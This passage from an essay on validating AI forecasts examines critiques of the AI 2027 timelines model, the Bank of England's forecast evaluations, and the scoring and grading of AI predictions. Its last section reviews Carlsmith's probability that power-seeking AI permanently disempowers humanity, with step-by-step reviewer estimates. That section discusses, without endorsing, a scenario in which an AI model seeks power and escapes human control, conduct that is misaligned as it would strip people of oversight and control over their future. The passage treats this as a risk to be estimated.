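To titotal, this was an unjustified equation. The forecasters later worked out that it wasn't the equation they had meant to use. Lifland had intended the multiplier minus one to grow by a constant percentage, which gives a halfway value of

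1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

This version never falls below 1, however far back it runs. The mistake had made AI's help with research grow much too quickly, and correcting it made Lifland's median about nine months later.

A reviewer would normally find this kind of bug by comparing the code with the write-up, but the write-up contained almost no equations. Lifland conceded that it was too vague to prove what the code was supposed to do. The best evidence of that was in the code, which stored its inputs as multipliers minus one. Without a written equation, a reviewer can't tell a coding error from a bad assumption, and titotal, who spotted the symptom, reasonably attributed it to a bad assumption.

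The bug also made the model's superexponential curve fit METR's earlier time-horizon measurements badly. Fixing it greatly improved that fit but worsened the exponential curve's. Lifland and colleagues admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run a backcast before publication. They also give less weight to the oldest measurements, because METR took them with a different set of very short tasks.

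In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that several of titotal's criticisms demanded too close a match with past data. His objection is fair for the oldest and noisiest measurements. But the check that exposed the bug didn't depend on noisy measurements, because it was clear without them that AI tools had not slowed research by 40% in 2022.

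### Where the write-up and the code disagreed

Lifland preferred the second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, which is roughly the score the forecasters would expect of the best human. It then adds the time needed to cross the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

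In the write-up, a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores reached 1.5 some time in 2026. But titotal found no such curve in the code. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal said the write-up omitted these ranges, then found them in a table and withdrew the criticism. Lifland said the curve had informed the dates but not determined them, and the team reworded the text to make this clear.

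The curve depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out close to the scores AI already had. The forecasters were right to reject that result, since METR's reference solutions scored much higher. But they agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and left it out of their next model.

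Another discrepancy was in a chart on the *AI 2027* website, which showed time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in 2027. Team members posted versions of it on social media as new AI models came out. Neither forecasting model had produced the curve. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The first version of the chart also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15.

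The team apologised and later found a separate bug in the chart's code. They pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the real model, so new AI models that landed on the curve were doing better than the real model typically predicted. The mistake had therefore made the team's evidence look weaker than it was. Still, readers who used the chart to judge the forecast were judging a curve that did not match the model.

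Some of the write-up's reasoning was also wrong. In a footnote, the forecasters argued that AI companies had been releasing their models sooner after training them, and counted this as a reason to expect superexponential growth. It is actually a reason against expecting it, because shorter delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies. The forecasters withdrew the argument. In December 2025, Lifland recorded an error in the estimate of how long it would take to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough. The original estimate was 6.9 months, and the corrected reasoning gave either 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

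### Other curves that fit the same data

Even if the code had been free of bugs, the choice of curve would have remained open. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted curves to them, including a superexponential of the kind used in *AI 2027* and a curve whose growth speeds up more gradually. These two curves each had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well. By 2030, the superexponential gave an infinite time horizon, while the more gradual curve gave a horizon of a few months.

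To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. The dates are when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Story | Jurkovic's horizon | Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential, with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
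| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress stalls at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

The curves were illustrations, and titotal endorsed none of them. Lifland and colleagues liked and agreed with this part of the critique. But they concluded that forecasters should publish more scenarios, while titotal thought people should make plans that would work under any of the curves.

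They also disagreed about complexity. By titotal's count, the time-horizon model had about nine parameters and the second model around five more, which titotal argued was far too many for 11 data points. Lifland and colleagues replied that they would have to adjust by intuition for anything important they left out, such as AI's help with research, and that readers can inspect a parameter more easily than an intuition. That is true, but each parameter set by judgement also gives the forecasters' expectations more room to shape the result. Lifland acknowledged that this had probably happened to some extent.

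### The case for superexponential growth

The forecasters' main defence of the disputed curve relies on METR measuring tasks by how long they take people. If an AI outperformed people on tasks of every length, there would be no limit to the length of task it could do, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

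Their second argument is that later doublings of task length should be easier because they depend more on skills that carry over from one long task to another. To go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend much more on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes.

These are better arguments than the original write-up contained, and titotal's scepticism about infinite horizons doesn't fully rebut them. The first still depends on the AI succeeding at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, which the original write-up described as doubtful. The second is hard to apply to AI that learns from examples because, as titotal noted, there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

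Neither argument shows when the acceleration begins, or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland later estimated the relative difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what the estimates implied for the formula. These estimates suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, but in the original simulation it began at 15 minutes or not at all.

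Johnson also objected that the model risked counting one piece of evidence twice. The main empirical support for the curve was that time horizons had grown faster since 2024, but the model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, which could explain the same faster growth. Lifland and colleagues replied that the two effects are distinct and that they rely mainly on the conceptual arguments. They conceded that the recent speed-up was weak evidence, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

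Later evidence gives them some support. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% time horizon on coding work that an AI can easily check is already growing superexponentially, because the AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. A superhuman coder would also need to do work that is hard to check, where poor judgement still holds AI back.

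### Is a flawed model better than none?

According to titotal, nobody should base life decisions on a model this weak, with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good record against data. Lifland and colleagues replied that people can't avoid betting on AI timelines, since even someone deciding whether to start law school does so, if only by assuming that nothing will change. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave military planners better prepared. They argued that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

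That is probably right for the forecasters, who know which parts they guessed. A reader who sees simulations, charts and five research supplements may trust the date more than the forecasters do, and a flawed model can be worse for that reader than an honest guess. Lifland had worried that a prominent disclaimer would lead people outside the field to dismiss the forecast, but added one in December 2025 stating that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain.

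### How far the forecast moved

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists the *AI 2027* bounties as $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing an important forecast enough that the team would have written the scenario substantially differently. Johnson and titotal each received $500.

Most of the published discussion was about titotal's review, but Johnson's had a larger effect on the forecast date. Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in the May 2025 update. The table shows how those changes and the later bug fix affected Lifland's median in the time-horizon model.

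| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Model diminishing returns to software research properly | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Allow for uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Allow for uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Raise software's share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
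| All the May changes together | 18 months later |
| Fix the bug behind titotal's backcast | 9 months later |

The effects of the individual May changes don't add up exactly to the total, because the changes interact and Lifland estimated each with a separate set of simulations. With all the corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

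The 10% rate that titotal heavily criticised affected the median less than the treatment of diminishing returns did. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate added only one month. This doesn't show that the superexponential assumption as a whole is sound, because uncertainty centred on 10% leaves the median roughly where it was.

Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025, Lifland's median was already 2030 after allowing for factors outside the models. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo said the critique would not significantly change that date, but Lifland later added a note saying it might.

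Reviewers sometimes move forecast dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues pointed out that correcting a few badly wrong parameters in Tom Davidson's takeoff model moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo had also found a forecast by someone at OpenAI that running transformative AI would take at least 100 million times as much computing power as running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. Critics are more likely to look for errors in forecasts that seem extreme to them. If they look for errors only in forecasts with early dates, the remaining errors will mostly be in those with late dates.

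### The conceptual-soundness test

A bank validator would ask whether the model's structure, assumptions and data were good enough for its intended use. In *50* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the *AI 2027* team produced its timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late in the project, mainly to set out its reasoning. Moving the scenario to 2028 or slowing its takeoff would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes.

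Kokotajlo similarly said that the scenario's year, 2027, came from his own median when the project began, which rested partly on a crude early version of the second model. Later modelling helped push that median back to 2028, though 2027 was still the most likely single year. The team considered moving the scenario back by about a year, but decided against it because the change would have taken extra work and left the implications much the same. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 implausible.

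The model roughly supports the claim that 2027 was plausible. The chance was still 30% after the corrections, which is high enough to take seriously. But a plausibility check is useful only if the model could have failed it, and failure was unlikely from the start because 45% of the runs followed a curve that reaches infinity within four years.

The model fails as an estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The forecasters neither justified the curve that largely determined the date nor compared it with past data. Their code also contained an error that shifted the estimate by nine months. At the least, nobody should have quoted the median without also giving the results for a purely exponential trend.

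### Hundreds of readers and the one supplement they skipped

Almost a million people had visited the website by the time titotal's critique appeared. The AI Futures Project says hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication. It thanks nearly 80 of them by name, including Yoshua Bengio, well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus, and two contributors to the timelines forecast, Jurkovic and Tolga Bilge.

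These reviewers were reading the scenario. Lifland sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but thought that almost none of them had looked at it. The team asked a few people to examine the timelines forecast in particular, mainly professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that then became a co-author. Their main task was to estimate parameter values, and nobody asked them to check the models' structure. They formed some opinions about the models and preferred the second one, but none of them raised the problems titotal found. By this account, almost no outsiders tested the model's structure before publication. Lifland estimated that the work on the timelines model was about 5% of the effort that went into the scenario.

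Running the code didn't guarantee finding the problems either. *The practical value of flawed models* describes its author's quick look at the simulation as an outsider. The author distrusted superexponential growth enough to set its probability to about zero, but didn't notice how strange the curve was or catch several other problems that titotal found.

The most useful checks took little work. Anyone who wrote the superexponential rule as an equation would have seen the 45-month limit, and running the model back to 2022 showed that something was wrong with the speed-ups. Comparing the charts with the code's output would have revealed the missing RE-Bench curve and the misleading public graph. The AI Futures Project paid the two reviewers $1,000 in total. If it had offered the same amount before publication to two people willing to try to break the timelines model, it would probably have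 caught most of these errors in the draft.

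## Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A model can have clean code and a sensible structure and still forecast badly. Checking for this requires comparing its forecasts with what happened, which validators call outcomes analysis. Central banks do this well because they forecast the same quantities every quarter and learn the results within a few years.

### How the Bank of England checks its forecasts

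The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is partly a response to Ben Bernanke's review. In it, Bank staff test a decade of forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficiency. The forecasts cover inflation, economic growth, wages and unemployment, up to three years ahead.

Accuracy is measured by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so a large miss counts for more than several small ones. The typical error calculated this way for inflation forecasts made a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25.

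To tell whether the forecasters got worse or the economy got harder to predict, staff calculate what other models would have forecast from the data available at the time. Over the decade, a simple extrapolation of past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead, and about the same size two and three years ahead. Outside forecasters did about as well as the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by the usual benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. The Bank did badly on current unemployment, where a simple extrapolation had errors about 70% smaller.

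Bias is the average error once overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Inflation forecasts two years ahead were 1.6 points too low on average, entirely because of the years after the pandemic. The benchmark models' forecasts were also too low, so this may have been bad luck. Unemployment forecasts were too high on average at every horizon. An evaluation in 2015 had found the same bias, so this error is more likely to come from the model.

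Efficient forecasts use all the available information. If forecasters who raise a forecast in February usually raise it again in May, they should have raised it more in February. Revisions to the Bank's inflation forecasts passed this test, but revisions to its growth and unemployment forecasts were partly predictable.

Staff also investigate individual misses. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. When staff put the actual energy prices into an updated model, about half the error disappeared. A rerun like this helps separate bad inputs from a bad model. Energy prices and other shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, so staff are now working on how wages and prices affect each other. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, and the Bank has published its code and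 data so outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Testing the fan charts

That evaluation covers only the Bank's central forecasts, but the Bank has also published ranges as fan charts. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* explains that these charts show the policy committee's judgement of how likely various outcomes are. The shaded fan covers 90% of the probability.

If the forecast ranges are right, about 36 of every 40 outcomes should fall inside them. Twelve misses out of 40 would suggest the ranges are too narrow. No misses would suggest they are too wide, since 40 independent forecasts with correct ranges would all succeed only about 1.5% of the time.

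A fuller test records the probability that the fan chart gave to a result at or below each actual outcome. Over many forecasts, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster in the middle, the fan is too wide, and if they cluster near 0 and 1, it is too narrow.

*Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of the Bank's charts, found that they widened too quickly. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) used about two decades of data and found that the inflation charts were well calibrated and the growth charts less so.

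The inflation charts could pass after an eight-point miss because the test mostly measures how often outcomes fall in unlikely places, and an outcome just above the fan counts almost as much as one far above it. Neighbouring quarters also share causes, so four bad quarters in a row are weaker evidence against the charts than four separate misses. Aikman and colleagues use tests that allow for these shared causes. They also compare the widths of the ranges, much as Cooke's information score does.

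### The Brier score

A scoring rule rewards forecasters for being both well calibrated and specific. One of the simplest is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI will pass some test by December. The score is 0.49 if it passes and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes the 30%, the expected score is

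0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Stating either 10% or 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. However, a single score mostly reflects luck, and it usually takes dozens of questions to distinguish skill from luck.

### When the event happens only once

The Automated Coder will arrive at most once, so forecasts of it can't be scored against repeated outcomes. Eli Lifland's forecast gives a 90% chance that it arrives by October 2070, so even a delay of 40 years would barely contradict him. The milestone is also hard to observe because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and companies are unlikely to test this by dismissing their engineers.

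The forecasts are conditional too. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It then decided to forecast AI progress at the fastest pace that is technically feasible. If governments impose a pause, nobody will be able to score those dates directly. The Bank's forecasts are conditional on the interest rates that markets expect, but staff can rerun them with the actual rates. AI forecasters could rerun an old forecast with the actual growth in computing power.

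Until the final outcome is known, the best way to test a forecast is to check its intermediate predictions. Forecasters should fix the dates, the data sources and the method of combining the results before they see any results. Otherwise they can drop a prediction that went badly or find a more favorable way to measure it.

A backcast tests a model against past outcomes, so it gives results immediately. For example, titotal ran the *AI 2027* timelines model back to 2022. For the test to be fair, the modeller should use only data available at the earlier date, as the Bank does. Even then, the modeller knows what happened and may have chosen a formula that fits it.

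Forecasters can also set thresholds for re-examining a model, such as an outcome outside its 90% range. Even if the model is well calibrated, one outcome in ten will fall outside that range, so a single miss should prompt an investigation but not a rejection of the model. It helps to decide beforehand what a surprising result would mean. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The pilot asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, to predict AI's acceleration and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. Later readers can check their own reactions against these answers.

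### What the panels predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with outcomes. He found that all three groups had underestimated progress, but experts less than superforecasters and the public.

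| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
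| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

All five forecasts in the table were too low, but the errors were related. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and most of the questions depended partly on whether that would last. Anyone who expected a return to the older, slower trend would have been too low on several of them. Todd often placed early forecasts halfway between the two trends, and later found that progress had stayed on the faster one.

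Forecasters were not always too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a benchmark on which their forecasts were too high, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from it. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of these problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

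The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported newer forecasts in June 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, assuming it happens this century. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both questions, whereas Todd found the opposite in the older forecasts.

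A reviewer can check such answers against each other before any outcome is known. The experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which is about 1.2 doublings in less than a year. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but they expected that to happen in 2030, at least three years later. They may have expected a sharp slowdown or answered the two questions without comparing them, and the Institute could ask them which.

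Reviewers also need to check how a question is worded. In one LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict how others would later judge AI's progress, but first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It revised the report after readers objected, as recorded in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. titotal published a full account of the mistake.

### Grading *AI 2027*

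The *AI 2027* scenario contains many dated predictions, so its authors can compare the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If a quantity takes 16 months to reach the level it reached after 12 months in the scenario, it is progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace.

The method of averaging makes a large difference. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and got an overall pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They based their headline figure of about 65% on the lower, less flattering results.

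By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. It had also changed what it counted. It dropped predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025 because they were old, and split AI's effect on software research into separate public and internal estimates. It skipped a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power because it lacked data.

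These decisions are defensible, and the group disclosed them. But the same people wrote the predictions, chose the metrics, estimated some of the values and decided which results to drop. An independent grader would at least have reported the August pace with and without the discarded predictions.

A single figure for pace also hides large differences between measures. The scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. AI's effect on software research was far behind schedule, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it, though people grading their own forecasts may be tempted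 to blame the measure.

The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority. The forecasters doubt this happened, because they think they would have heard by now. But they correctly predicted that Chinese AI would be about six months behind the best American models. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern in an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose technical predictions mostly held up while the political ones mostly didn't. Accurate predictions about capabilities are therefore only weak evidence that a scenario's political predictions are right.

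Another metric would make *AI 2027* look much too fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses new data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete in real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those in the companies' data. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so these data do not measure quite what the scenario predicted, but they may be closer to what matters for replacing engineers.

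### The November 2026 miss

In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that its model and evidence had noticeably improved and that it felt somewhat more confident. Within three months, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a factor of 1.7 for AI's contribution, which is about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

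Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model gave a figure as high as 1.7 less than a 4% chance. If 1.7 is right, the Brier score for that forecast is at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. The model also missed on a quantity that its authors had recently revised. Lower estimates of AI's early help with research were a large part of why the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in December 2025.

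The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is still 80%, that range implies an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the low end, the August model's miss would have been much smaller.

To get a new forecast from the old model, the authors filtered its simulations:

1. Run the model many times, drawing the parameter values from the existing ranges.
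2. In each simulated history, find how much AI was speeding up progress in November 2026.
3. Discard the histories that do not match METR's estimate.
4. Take the arrival dates of the Superhuman AI Researcher from those that remain.

The resulting median was February 2027. In a typical surviving history, AI's research judgement had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the forecast later, because most of the surviving histories had a higher acceleration than that.

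Filtering is a sound way to learn from an exact measurement, but METR's figure is a rough estimate. Suppose the model had given a 40% chance to an acceleration of about 1.3 and a 4% chance to one of about 1.7, and that METR would be half as likely to report its figure if the true value were 1.3 as if it were 1.7. The lower value would still be five times as probable, since 40% × ½ is five times 4%. Filtering on 1.7 alone would discard the more probable value. However, anyone who thinks the model was badly wrong has little reason to trust its original 40%.

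Besides filtering, the authors used simpler methods, none of which gave a date later than mid-2028, even though most of them assumed no further speed-up from automation. All of the authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although in August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They warned that their haste might have left modelling errors but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions, which was a lot of confidence given that they had not yet found out why the model missed.

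### The sceptics' replies

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later argued that extra computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out computing power for training as a major cause, but not for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

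This would not fully explain the August model's error if the pace of progress has really doubled, because dividing 2 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 to explain. But if the true acceleration is near METR's lower figure of 1.3, almost none of it would be left to attribute to AI.

Tadepalli also used a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated from this that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Both figures are far below 1.7, though they are probably too low because the comparison leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be larger.

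Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and complained that they should have changed their minds months before. That complaint is an informal version of the Bank's efficiency test. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November.

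Three moves in the same direction suggest a bias, but there are too few revisions to prove one. Three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also shows that the same forecasters moved their dates later during 2025.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts METR's estimate and considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

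### What a validator would demand

A bank validator faced with such a miss could ask for recalibration, a rebuild or limits on the model's use. The limits should come first because they take no research. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Most of their simple methods forecast no further than the Superhuman AI Researcher, so this forecast depends heavily on the model that had just missed. A validator would let them publish the forecast as a provisional judgement, alongside the August forecast and the filtered results for 1.7 and for METR's low and high figures. Nobody should use the filtered model alone to set a policy date.

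Recalibration means changing the parameter values so that the model fits the new evidence, and filtering is a quick way to do that. Recalibration would be enough if the August inputs were wrong and the formula was right. The authors could test this as the Bank did with energy prices, by rerunning the August model with today's best estimates of coding uplift and computing power. A result near 1.7 would mean that the inputs were wrong. Otherwise, the model would need rebuilding, probably starting with how it turns faster coding into faster research.

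The validator should also ask the forecasters to write down a prediction of METR's next estimate now. According to the authors' figures, AI added 20% to the pace of progress in May and 70% in November. If that percentage rises by the same amount in the next six months, AI will multiply the pace by 2.2 in May 2027. If it rises by the same factor, the multiplier will be about 3.5. A multiplier still near 1.7 would count against both projections and should trigger another review. METR's present range is too wide to distinguish 2.2 from 3.5 confidently, so the forecasters would also have to say in advance how precise the next measurement needs to be.

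## Reviewing probabilities of catastrophe

Reviewers have to judge a probability of catastrophe by how its author built it, because they can't wait for the outcome to check it. If people permanently lost control of the world to AI, it would be too late to correct the model. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because such a year is very likely whether the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 1% or 10%.

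### Six probabilities multiplied together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier statements are true:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

| Statement about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, grasps the value of power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
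| 2. There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | Most useful work may not require planning or strategic awareness |
| 3. AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | Testing may expose the problem first |
| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act |
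| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still regain control |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | The AI may create a good future anyway |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The evidence behind the steps is uneven. Carlsmith took the first probability partly from other Open Philanthropy research that the report doesn't discuss, and admitted he hadn't thought much about the last. The fourth statement is the most concrete because it gives a figure, $1 trillion, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The third depends on what "much harder" means, so people who give it different probabilities may only be interpreting it differently.

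The 5% also covers just one kind of catastrophe and leaves out AI that gives dangerous power to the wrong people. Even power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six statements being true, for example if someone built it out of scientific curiosity when incentives were weak. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

Small changes to the inputs compound quickly. If the first five probabilities were each ten percentage points higher, the overall probability would be 12%. If they were each ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Few people could explain why a premise has a 65% chance of being true rather than 55% or 75%, yet that much uncertainty at each of the five steps produces a nearly sevenfold range. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between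 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which arguments were freshest in mind.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 without giving new values for the steps. Adding ten points to each of the first five steps would bring the total above 10%. So would doubling the fifth from 40% to 80%, which would mean a much bleaker view of whether people could recover from a disaster. A reviewer should ask for the new values, because the total alone doesn't show what changed.

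### Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects reviews commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer. It leaves out reviews by people who did not agree to publication, including an academic economist. Twelve reviewers' estimates are public. Their median is about 3%, but four are below 1% and three are 30% or more.

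With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same statements to superforecasters in 2023. They first answered alone, then discussed their answers on a shared platform and revised them.

| Statement | Superforecasters | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible | 80% | 10% | Over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 20% | 90% |
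| 3. Safe versions much harder | 58% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | Under 1% | 95% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 40% | Under 0.1% | 98% |
| Overall | 1% | 0.00002% | Over 77% |

The rows for statements 2 to 6 leave out Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged several of those statements. The reviewer with the lowest answer on statement 6 may have misread it.

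The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that such AI would be possible by 2070, but expected serious trouble if it was. The engineer thought the AI was 90% likely, but gave only a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, reasoning that smaller accidents would come first and serve as warnings. If such AI were certain to be possible by 2070, Wallace's other figures would imply a 17% risk and the engineer's only 2.5%. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so this difference now matters more than their agreement on the total.

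Comparing the steps also shows which disagreements are worth debating. Carlsmith's overall probability is more than 200,000 times David Thorstad's. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third statement and 0.5% to the fifth, while Carlsmith gave 40% to both, and these two differences account for a factor of 32,000. Debating when powerful AI will arrive would hardly narrow the gap, since Thorstad thought the first statement more likely than Carlsmith did.

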